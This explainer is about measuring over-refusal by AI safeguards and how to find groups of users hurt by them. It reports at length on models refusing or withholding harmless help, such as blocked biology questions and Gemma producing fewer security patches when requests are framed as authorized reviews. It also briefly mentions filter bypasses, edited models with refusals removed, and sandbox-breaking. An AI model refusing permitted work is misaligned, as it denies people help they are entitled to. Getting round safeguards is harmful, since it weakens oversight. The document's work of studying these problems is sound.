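Anthropic gives two reasons for blocking some requests that are probably harmless. The first is that missing a dangerous request could be far worse than blocking a harmless one. The second is that these blocked requests form a safety margin, so a user who finds a way around the filters may reach only the margin and not the dangerous material beyond it. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

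The trade-off can be put as a simple inequality. Let *q* be the chance that a certain kind of request comes from someone who means harm, *H* the extra harm that Fable 5's answer would enable, and *B* the benefit to a legitimate user of getting Fable 5's answer instead of the weaker model's. Blocking that kind of request is worthwhile if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*B*

If one request in a million is malicious, *H* has to be about a million times as large as *B*. Anthropic argues that *H* could be that large in biology, where misuse could be "catastrophic". It judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In one test, the model outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That virus is used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

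Malicious requests are also hard to distinguish from legitimate research. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers exploit this overlap by disguising dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

These arguments are reasonable for advanced virology, but they don't justify blocking a question about giraffes. Anyone could get an equally good answer from a textbook, so *H* is practically zero. Anthropic defends those blocks on the practical grounds that it did not yet have a more precise classifier, and that waiting for one would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months.

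Whether that was the right choice depends on how much people outside biology gained from the earlier release and how much the biology users lost by getting Opus answers in the meantime. Anthropic's announcements give no estimate of either, and no figures for *q* or *H*.

### What the revisions changed

The first revision made the filters stricter. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It warned that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

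Later revisions loosened the filters. For the biology update in August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the figures for the most recent version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* covers the previous version.

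| Revision in 2026 | Reported reduction | Still sent to Opus models |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | Life-science research and development; penetration testing; writing exploits |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 | Most biology research tasks; penetration testing; writing exploits |

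The 85% figure is also an average, and it hides the fact that one group gained almost nothing. As an invented example, suppose that 88 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or homework, and 12 were professional research. If the update eliminated 85 of the everyday fallbacks and none of the research ones, fallbacks would fall by 85% overall, but by 97% for everyday users and not at all for researchers. Anthropic described the updated Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September, it described the same 85% reduction more narrowly, as applying to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

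The update reached Anthropic's own apps and developer platform on August 6 and was due to reach the versions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host later. In the meantime, two people could send the same harmless question to the same model and get different results, depending on which product they used.

Cybersecurity blocks fell partly because Anthropic changed what it permits, and not only because detection improved. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for software vulnerabilities, which its filters had previously blocked. This change helps defenders, but it doesn't show that the filters became better at recognizing harmless requests.

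According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by 60% and biology blocks by 40%, so if there were few blocks of any other kind, cybersecurity must have made up roughly three-quarters of the total before the change. The overall figure therefore reflects the change for programmers and security staff more than the change for biologists.

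Multiplying the two reductions to get a 91% fall in biology blocks since June would be unreliable, because the August figure covered mostly everyday questions and the two figures may come from different mixes of users and products. If the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in Fable 5.1, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks added little protection.

### Access for verified professionals

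Most of what remains blocked is legitimate daily work for some people. Anthropic addresses this by verifying users' identities outside the conversation instead of relying on a claim that anyone could type. Linder and colleagues also suggest tiered access, with more permissive rules for users who pass stricter checks.

Anthropic has two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program began with reduced safeguards on certain Opus and Sonnet models for defensive security work. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives scientists a version of Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research. By November 2026, organizations could apply for Mythos through either programme. Large customers can also scan their code with Mythos 5.2 through a separate product, Claude Security, without joining the Cyber Verification Program.

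Verified access is probably the best available solution for a drug company or an established security team. It is less useful for someone who can't plan ahead, such as a responder who has never applied and finds an intruder on a Saturday. Students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. Access has also depended on nationality and location. In September, only certain US organizations could use Mythos 5.1.

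The programmes also complicate measurement, because once professional biologists move to Mythos, the share of blocked requests in Fable's traffic falls even if the filter stays the same.

### What field records leave out

None of these records includes the same requests with the safeguard switched off. Hugging Face, for example, doesn't know how well the commercial models would have analysed its log. Anthropic could make this comparison, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. It could send a sample of blocked biology questions to both and have experts compare the answers without knowing which was which.

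One advantage of the competition over company traffic is that the researchers knew who the users were. Anthropic sees far more requests but usually can't confirm whether a person asking about a toxin is a pharmacologist or an attacker. Its counts of "false positives" therefore depend on a judgment about the text, which may repeat the classifier's mistakes.

Complaints are a much weaker record, because people rarely post about a question the model answered normally. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users had harmless requests blocked and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Such reports are useful for finding slices to test, but they don't show how many users were affected.

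People who leave quietly don't appear in the complaints or in later traffic. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

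## Evidence from inside the model: is the ability lost or withheld?

The effects of safety training are harder to interpret than those of a safety classifier because training changes the model itself. If a trained model fails on a slice, it may still hold the information without expressing it (suppression), or training may have removed the information (erasure). Unlearning aims at erasure, but most safety fine-tuning aims only to change how the model responds.

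A developer can often release withheld knowledge by adjusting when the model refuses, which may take only a few examples, but has to reteach lost knowledge with training data that covers the affected area. Scores based on outputs can't show which repair is needed, because a refusal gets no credit in either case.

Sometimes rewording the prompt is enough to show whether an ability is lost or withheld. OLMo-2-7B used almost no African American English by default but produced it on request, so it still had the ability. When a model keeps refusing, researchers have to look inside it to find out.

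### Reading the answer behind a refusal

*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tested 26 models on public opinion in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. The 864 questions came from two surveys with 1.53 million responses, so the team could compare each model's answer with what people in that country had said. They classed 47 questions as benign, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive, with the last group covering subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, women's equality and religious tolerance.

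If a model answers *ŷ* and the survey average is *y*, on a scale from *a* to *b*, the accuracy is

1 − |*ŷ* − *y*|/(*b* − *a*)

People in Jordan averaged 3.0 on a four-point question about whether university matters more for boys. A model that answered 2 would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

A refusal contains no number to score. As with the multiple-choice scoring of MMLU, though, the researchers could read the probability *p*ₖ that the model gave to each valid answer *k* as its first token, even when it was about to refuse. They rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. The implied answer is then

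Σ *k* *p*ₖ / Σ *p*ₖ

Suppose, with invented figures, that the digits 1 to 4 have probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.2%. After rescaling, these become 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, and the implied answer is 2.8. That answer would have an accuracy of 0.93 on the Jordanian question.

When the models did answer, the most probable option matched the written answer 92.5% of the time. The method assumes that these probabilities are just as meaningful when a model is about to refuse.

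### What the refusals concealed

The instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. On the sensitive questions, the implied answers behind the refusals had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that the models had often formed a reasonable answer but safety training stopped them from giving it.

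The difference of 0.028 is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The comparison may favour the refusals slightly, because an implied answer, unlike a written one, can fall between two options. A fairer version used implied answers for both groups and compared refusals with answers to the same question. The difference was 0.025 and statistically significant.

The concealed answers still support suppression even if they are no better, because they should have been clearly worse if training had erased the knowledge.

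Comparing one model at several stages of training gives further evidence. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on the sensitive questions.

| Stage of training | Refused (%) | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5 | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3 | 0.599 |
| Direct preference optimization | 18.6 | 0.670 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 35.7 | 0.667 |

After supervised fine-tuning, refusals almost quadrupled and accuracy did not fall, possibly because the model stopped answering the questions it was worst at. To check this in the smaller 7-billion-parameter version, the researchers looked only at questions it had answered at every stage. Accuracy on those questions still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after preference optimization.

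The researchers could also move Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate between 0% and 100% by altering internal activity linked to refusal, although they tried only 20 questions at each setting.

### Questions answered freely and wrongly

Zahraei and colleagues class 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as suppression, because models often refused them but were fairly accurate when they answered. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but got public opinion wrong. The team expects that only better training data would help with those, since there is no refusal to remove. The remaining nine questions had neither problem.

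Changing the prompt's wording gave some support to this division. Instead of telling the model to imagine being, say, Egyptian, a second version of the prompt asked how an average Egyptian would respond. This lowered the refusal rate on sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6% and made the answers more accurate. The answers behind the remaining refusals were now less accurate than the ones given freely, as one would expect if the new wording had led the model to give the better answers it had been withholding.

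The division by topic is less convincing. The paper presents questions about LGBTQ+ people as typical of suppression and questions about gender equality as typical of wrong answers, but when models answered, their accuracy was 0.58 on both topics. They refused 42% of the LGBTQ+ questions and 22% of the gender equality questions, so removing the refusals on LGBTQ+ questions would probably produce many wrong answers as well as correct ones.

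### How far the result reaches

The main finding depends on 29 questions that the researchers chose. When three language models rated all the questions for sensitivity, the most sensitive quarter contained 222 questions, including the original 29. On this wider set, the average difference in accuracy between concealed and given answers disappeared. The concealed answers still matched the spread of survey responses better than the given answers did, but the advantage was about half as large as before. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that suppression is concentrated in the few topics that safety training targets. It could also mean that the original 29 questions happened to favour their hypothesis.

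The accuracy measure is also lenient. An implied answer in the middle of a four-point scale scores 0.67 even when the survey average is a full point away, so a model with little knowledge could score fairly well. In a separate check, the concealed answers contained only weak information about the particular country. The models may have withheld mostly a general impression of the region.

The method also can't explain any single refusal. Reversing the answer labels changed the accuracy for a single question by 0.147 on average, about five times the main difference. The researchers therefore consider the measure valid only for large groups of responses.

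Human annotators found a substantive answer in 27% of a sample of 500 responses labeled as refusals. Correcting for this across all 26 models lowered the excess refusal of sensitive questions only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but for one Arabic-specialized model it fell from 20.5 to 1.9.

Training probably does more than suppress answers. An appendix concludes that it also partly counteracts the information behind them, though suppression is the larger effect. The signs of this second effect come from models that had already had alignment training, and there was no base model for comparison.

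The problem is avoidable, since GPT-5 refused sensitive questions 2.9 points less often than benign ones and had the highest accuracy of any model tested on the sensitive ones.

The results by country also show why refusals and accuracy should be reported together. On the sensitive questions, models were most accurate about Palestine, at 0.731, and least accurate about Algeria, at 0.532. But they also refused questions about Palestine most often, 35.2% of the time. A test that scored only the answers would rank Palestine as the country the models handle best.

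### Harmfulness in low-resource languages

Models often fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages, and here again they could either lack the necessary information or fail to act on it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba.

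The researchers used the models' internal activity on prompts in high-resource languages to build a harmfulness score, then applied it to the other languages. The score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, so the information was present in the models. But low-resource prompts scored lower overall, so harmful ones often fell short of the level that normally goes with a refusal, and the models did not reliably refuse them.

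Recalibration helped, which is consistent with this explanation. The team used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language to set a new threshold and adjust the model's tendency to refuse while it was running, without retraining it. The refusal rate for harmful prompts in the six languages rose to 67.2%. But calibration was not the only obstacle. In Qwen2.5, the new classifier had correctly flagged about two-thirds of the harmful prompts that the model still answered.

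The repair also caused local damage, although refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 9.8% to 12.7% across the three models and six languages. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 in two of the languages.

| Qwen2.5, harmless prompts refused | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 11.6 | 25.6 |
| Yoruba | 39.8 | 48.6 |

With 500 harmless prompts per language, the 14-point rise in Sinhala is too large to be chance. In Yoruba, the original model refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Aziz and colleagues had no versions of the models without safety training, so they can't tell whether that training caused the high refusal rate in Yoruba.

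### Security work with and without the refusals

In *Beyond Refusal*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with public copies that outsiders had edited to refuse less. The tasks were all defensive security work, from spotting a vulnerability in code to fixing it.

For spotting vulnerabilities, the edited copies did not give many more usable answers than the original models, which suggests the originals were not withholding much help. Both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time. The edited Qwen did so 91.7% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the original. Accuracy differed by only about one point in each pair, with the original Gemma and the edited Qwen slightly ahead. The edited copies were somewhat better at finding the exact vulnerable line, but every version was poor at this. The edited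 Qwen's first guess was right 7.0% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the original.

The large difference appeared when the researchers asked Gemma to fix 59 vulnerabilities in Java programs. They phrased each request first in ordinary code-review language, then as an authorized security review, and then in professional security terms.

| Wording | Usable patches, original Gemma | Usable patches, edited Gemma |
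|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code review | 32 of 59 | 40 of 59 |
| Authorized review or security terms | 21 of 118 | 80 of 118 |

Security wording cut the original Gemma's rate of usable patches from 54% to 18%, while the edited model's rate stayed at 68%. The vulnerabilities were the same each time, so the original model could produce usable patches for more of them than it did under security wording. This is good evidence that it was withholding help.

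Stating that the review was authorized reduced the original's usable patches from 32 to 13. This fits the results of the student competition, where refused prompts clustered by overall meaning and not just by attack words.

There was no sign that safety training had erased the ability to fix code. With ordinary wording, the original Gemma produced slightly more patches that passed the final tests in all three languages: 2 against 1 in Java, 6 against 5 in Python, and 7 against 4 in C and C++. These numbers are too small to show that the original Gemma was better.

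As in the language comparisons, the editing may have damaged other abilities. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) notes that an earlier study of security agents found that such editing greatly improved performance in some model families and worsened it in others. It adds that research on the general technique does not validate every edited model that people release.

### Testing causes by repairing them

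Researchers can also test an explanation for over-refusal by changing the supposed cause during training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* blames the similarity between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming. If a developer trains a model to refuse a harmful prompt *x*, its chance of refusing another prompt *x*′ changes roughly as

Δ*P*(refuse | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

where *K* measures how similarly the two prompts act on the model's weights. When *K* is high, refusal spreads from one prompt to the other.

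The paper's repair adds a stage of contrastive training before the usual safety fine-tuning. This stage uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, and pushes the model's internal representations of the two groups apart. The table compares the results with those of safety fine-tuning alone.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Safe replies to harmful prompts (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
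|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72 → 83 | 72 → 81 | 59 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 → 71 | 95 → 94 | 71 → 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 → 85 | 93 → 91 | 61 → 59 |

Over-refusal fell a lot with little or no loss of safety. The extra harmless prompts alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers added the same prompts to ordinary fine-tuning instead, the larger Qwen answered 53% and Llama stayed at 59%. However, a word filter identified the refusals, so the scores may count some useless replies as answers.

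Llama and the larger Qwen also lost some ability. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%. The larger Qwen's fell from 47% to 44%, even though its average over five knowledge tests rose by about 2 points.

Kim and Kim tested a different cause, the stock refusal sentence at the start of many safety examples. Removing it from the examples raised Llama 3.1's compliance with harmless prompts from 39% to 71%, with little loss of safety. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. On four sets of prompts designed to get around safeguards, compliance averaged 20% without the refusal sentence and 21% with it.

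The sentence's fixed wording seems to matter more than its meaning. When the researchers instead began every explanation with "Thank you for asking!", which is not a refusal, compliance was only 44%. With 15 differently worded refusal sentences, it was 55%. A repeated opening may teach the model to react to alarming words and begin its reply the same way each time.

They then used this effect to create local damage on purpose. They chose five alarming words and trained five versions of the model, one for each word. In each version, the refusal sentence appeared only in the safety examples that contained that version's word, about 51 of 256. They tested every version on 50 harmless prompts per word. The table's middle column averages the results of the four versions that linked the refusal sentence to a word other than the one being tested.

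| Word in the harmless prompt | No refusal sentences (%) | Sentence linked to another word (%) | Sentence linked to this word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80 | 83 | 70 |
| kill | 82 | 82.5 | 76 |
| money | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| steal | 64 | 65.5 | 52 |
| shoot | 88 | 88.5 | 72 |

Compliance was lowest in the last column for all five words. With 50 prompts each, some individual differences could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all five went in the same direction. The effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. Compliance on "money" prompts fell by 18 points even when the refusal sentence was linked to something else.

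This experiment is the closest either repair study comes to breaking down its results by topic, social group or language. Otherwise, both report one score per benchmark, so a repair could have helped most users and left one group no better off.

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) sorted 340 harmless prompts into 12 types. DeepSeek-Coder fully or partly refused 21% of them overall, but none of the requests for definitions and 80% of the questions about fictional characters' private details. Some of the partial refusals were reasonable, such as replying that Harry Potter's social security number is unknown. Changes at the time of use, such as rephrasing prompts, recovered many answers to harmless prompts but could weaken safety.

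## How to test slices and search for damaged ones

A developer can test slices named in advance, such as virology questions or prompts in Yoruba, and then search for damaged slices nobody has thought of. Testing named slices is much easier because ordinary statistics are enough.

### Testing a named slice

A sound test has five steps:

1. Write down the slices, and a comparison slice, before seeing any results. Good candidates are close to what the intervention targets or have little training data.
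2. Collect harmless prompts for each slice, including some that sound dangerous. If the slices are dialects or languages, use versions of the same prompts.
3. Give every prompt to the model with and without the intervention, keeping all other settings the same.
4. Label each reply as help, a refusal or a deflection. Have people check a sample of the labels in every slice, since automatic judges make more mistakes in some languages than in others.
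5. Report the change in each slice with a 95% interval, next to the change in the comparison slice.

It helps to run some harmful prompts too, so that Youden's *J* can show whether the model still refuses what it should.

The table gives invented results for a safety fine-tune, as percentages of replies.

| Prompts | Help | Refusal | Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, before | 80 | 12 | 8 |
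| Standard English, after | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| Dialect, before | 72 | 12 | 16 |
| Dialect, after | 60 | 15 | 25 |

The difference in differences for help is (60 − 72) − (78 − 80) = −10, so help fell 10 points more for dialect speakers than for speakers of standard English. The same calculation gives +1 for refusals and +9 for deflections, so a researcher who counted only refusals would have found almost no local damage.

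Percentage points can mislead when the starting rates are very different. If refusals rise from 1% to 4% in one slice and from 20% to 25% in another, the second rise is larger in points, but refusals in the first slice have quadrupled. Reporting the rates before and after training lets readers judge for themselves.

Models also give different answers to the same prompt across runs. A simple control is to run the unchanged model twice on the same prompts and count how many get help in one run and a refusal in the other.

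Because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, comparing their scores shows how much the safeguards lower performance. Anthropic published both scores for version 5.1. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. The cybersecurity safeguards caused the gap, although the tasks were not about cybersecurity. The safeguards must have affected at least one task in twenty, but the overall gap doesn't show which ones.

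### How many prompts a test needs

A test can miss real damage if it has too few prompts. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of a given size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the two versions of the model get separate sets of prompts, the number of prompts that each version needs is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

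where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates before and after. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 80% to 70%, this gives 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290.

Using the same prompts for both versions is far more efficient. If a share *b* of the prompts get a worse result after the intervention and a share *c* get a better one, then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²]/(*b* − *c*)²

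Suppose the score falls from 80% to 70% because 12% of prompts get worse and 2% improve. The formula then gives 7.85 × 0.13/0.01, or about 100 prompts. As with matched prompts, fewer prompts are needed because the other 86% have the same result both times.

Smaller effects need many more prompts:

| Change to detect | Separate prompts, per version | Same prompts for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 100 |
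| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 275 |
| Excess loss of 10 points (80 to 78 against 72 to 60) | 610 in each slice | 190 in each slice |

(The paired figures assume that 2% of prompts improve in the first two rows. In the last row, 15% get worse and 3% improve in dialect, while 5% get worse and 3% improve in standard English.)

A difference in differences needs more data than a simple fall because both slices contribute noise. With 300 prompts in each slice, the standard error of the 10-point excess loss would be

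√((0.1656 + 0.0796)/300) = 0.029

where the two numbers in the inner brackets are *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² for each slice. The 95% interval then runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the damage is clearly real, but its size is uncertain.

### Testing many slices at once

A developer who tests 100 undamaged slices at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

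The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 100 slices would then need a *p*-value below 0.0005. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the intervention had no effect. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but each test needs about 2.4 times as many prompts. For example, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 240 paired prompts instead of 100.

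The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It accepts some false alarms but limits their average share of the findings to a chosen level *q*. The developer sorts the *p*-values of all *L* slices from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *r* for which

*p*₍ᵣ₎ ≤ *qr*/*L*

and reports the first *r* slices. With 100 slices and *q* = 0.10, the limits for the first four ranks are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. If the smallest *p*-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0029 and 0.012, and none further down the list meets its limit, the procedure reports three slices. Bonferroni would report only one. For a first screen, missing real damage is probably worse than checking a false alarm, so Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice.

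Developers often want to reduce the results to one number again, and the choice of number matters. Here is another invented example:

| Slice | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| Dialect | 72 | 60 | −12 |
| Low-resource language | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| Medical questions | 83 | 82 | −1 |
| Average over slices | 70 | 66 | −4 |

Averaging over slices gives each one equal weight, so a rare slice counts for more than it would in ordinary traffic. But the average still shrinks the 12-point loss to 4, and with 100 slices the loss would almost vanish. The worst-slice score is 44, for the low-resource language. It shows which users the model serves worst, but it fell by only one point and doesn't measure the damage to the dialect, which shows up only when we look for the largest drop in any slice.

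Chance inflates the largest observed drop. Suppose a developer tests 100 undamaged slices with 100 paired prompts each, and in every slice about 5% of prompts get worse and 5% improve at random. The largest observed drop would typically be about 8 points. Anyone who reports the largest drop should therefore retest that slice with new prompts.

### Searching combinations of labels

Nobody can list every slice in advance. The oldest search methods use labels the test items already have, such as topic, length or language. They turn the labels into yes/no properties and look for combinations with unusually high error rates. With 20 properties, there are 9,920 ways to specify up to three of them, for example "long, about medicine and not in English".

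Slice Finder (2019) searches such combinations and tests them for statistical significance as it goes. SliceLine (2021) uses matrix calculations to evaluate a very large number of combinations quickly.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) ran SliceLine on questions they had given to Claude Haiku 4.5. On a sample from LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, the model got 51% of the questions wrong overall, but 93% wrong in one group that SliceLine found. The questions in that group had fairly short documents, shared many words with those documents, and came with few names or similar phrases. On MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, the model got 44% wrong overall and 57% wrong in the worst group.

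The LongBench group is easy to describe, but it is hard to see why those three properties together should cause trouble. The group may well be due to chance, since the sample has only 115 questions. Label searches also can't find slices that the labels don't describe, such as a dialect slice in a test set with no dialect labels.

### Searching by similarity

Other methods avoid labels by grouping items that a model represents in similar ways. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did a simple version of this with x-rays in their work on hidden stratification. Domino, from 2022, is a more developed method:

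1. A separate, general-purpose model computes an embedding of each item, so that similar items lie close together.
2. The developer adds the tested model's prediction for the item and the correct answer.
3. A clustering algorithm forms groups whose members are similar in content and also in how the model handles them.
4. The developer ranks the groups by error rate and looks for what the members of the worst ones have in common.

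Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a variant that omits the correct answers, so that it can also group new, unlabelled images. For image *i* with embedding *z*ᵢ and prediction *ŷ*ᵢ, the algorithm chooses groups *j* that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*j*) *P*(*z*ᵢ | *j*) *P*(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^γ

A larger γ makes the groups depend more on the model's predictions and less on what the images look like.

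In one test with chest x-rays, the researchers added two artificial marks that correlated with the disease in the training images, and treated only one as known. The search found the larger gap that the other mark caused, which comparing images with and without the known mark had missed.

They also searched real images without added marks. A model that looked for enlarged hearts was right about 90% of the time in most of the 15 groups, but less than 60% of the time in the worst. None of the 20 available patient and image labels, such as age and sex, had revealed a group that bad. In skin images, accuracy was only 5% in one group of 738. That group was about 1% of the test set, too small to affect overall accuracy much.

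The skin result is less informative than it looks. Only 17 of the 738 images showed a malignant lesion, so an accuracy of 5% means that the model wrongly flagged at least 684 harmless ones. The researchers had set γ to 50, which gives the predictions a lot of influence on the grouping, so the algorithm may have mainly collected images that the model called malignant. In a dataset where cancer is rare, most such calls are wrong. Grouping items by how the model handled them generally carries this risk. A search for damage from safety training could similarly return a group best described as "prompts that the model refused".

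Tests with known error slices show how often these methods find the right items. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on a public benchmark of image classifiers. The table shows the percentage of the top ten images in each discovered slice that belonged to the known slice. The columns separate slices by cause: a misleading feature, rarity, or wrong labels.

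| Method | Misleading feature | Rare subset | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

MCSD is the team's own method. It links each item to its nearest neighbours and then gives every item a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, so as to maximize

Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on item *i*, and *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if item *j* is among the nearest neighbours of item *i* and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours items with high loss, and the second favours items that are close together. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. MCSD needs only a loss for each item, so it also works outside classification. For safety testing, the loss could be the fall in helpfulness after an intervention.

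Even MCSD got four or five of the top ten images wrong. A developer should treat the output of such a search as a hint about where to look.

### Starting from a few known failures

Sometimes a developer already has a few examples from a slice, perhaps from complaints, and wants to find the rest. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's judgments to guide this kind of search. The person marks a few items as inside or outside the slice, and the method trains a small classifier on them. It then picks the item the classifier is least certain about, has the person label it, retrains the classifier and repeats.

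The team tried this on online comments, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to represent each one. A few hundred labels were enough to recognize slices such as comments about women or Christians. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad", were harder to recognize, probably because those comments have few words in common. Even so, the best classifier for "disagree" reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 available labels.

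That is a large reduction, but accuracy is a weak measure for a small slice. If 15% of the comments are in the slice, a classifier that always outputs "no" is right 85% of the time. The answers also seem to have come from labels already in the dataset. Real checkers would hesitate and disagree, especially about a slice nobody has defined yet.

The approach works well for complaints about safety filters. If a user reports that a filter blocked a question about giraffes, that question is the first example, and a checker can then help find out whether the damaged slice is animals, evolution or all of school biology.

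### Comparing two models directly

Most search methods look for places where one model does badly, so they mix damage from an intervention with weaknesses the model already had. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead searches for kinds of text on which two models differ, which suits comparing a model before and after an intervention.

BehaviorBox works on single words in context:

1. A separate language model produces a 768-number embedding for each word in a large collection of text.
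2. The method adds two more numbers, the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave to that word. It scales them up so that the embedding does not drown them out.
3. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input using a few active features out of many, learns 3,000 features from these lists.
4. For each feature, the method collects up to 50 of the words that activate it most. It keeps the feature only if the two models clearly differ on them, for example by a median of more than 0.1 in probability.
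5. A language model describes what the words have in common, then checks its own description. The researchers correct or discard the bad ones.

Tjuatja and Neubig compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on text from websites, books, code and other sources. Perplexity was 9.9 for the base model and 13.9 for the chat model, so chat training made the model worse overall at predicting ordinary text. But the chat model did better on 17 of the 26 features on which the two clearly differed, including narrative style, web markup and some common phrases. The base model did better on source information and archival formatting.

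In this case the average hid local gains inside a broad loss, but the search can just as well find local losses inside a broad gain. When Tjuatja and Neubig compared base models of different sizes, the larger ones were better at text with vernacular and unusual spellings, which would not have been clear from overall perplexity.

They also tested whether the features could predict what models write. They used the features that separated a Llama model from an OLMo model to predict which of the two would use each of eight strings, such as tabs or commas, more often. Six of the eight predictions were correct.

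No one has yet shown that BehaviorBox can find damage from safety training. The chat models had gone through much more than safety training. The method also compares word probabilities, and a model can predict medical text well but still refuse a medical question. Tjuatja and Neubig note that the method could in principle work on whole documents instead of words. A developer could then try it on harmless prompts, replacing the word probabilities with each model version's probability of refusing.

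### How searching produces false slices

A search examines a huge number of groups and reports the most extreme, so it will find something even when errors are random. Testing 9,920 combinations at the 5% level would produce nearly 500 false alarms. Repantis and colleagues designed a check for this problem, called JANUS:

1. Fix a list of yes/no properties and split the test items into a discovery set and a holdout set.
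2. In the discovery set, calculate the error rate of items with each property minus the error rate of items without it.
3. Create decoys by shuffling the yes/no values of a property among the items. A decoy has no real connection to the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance.
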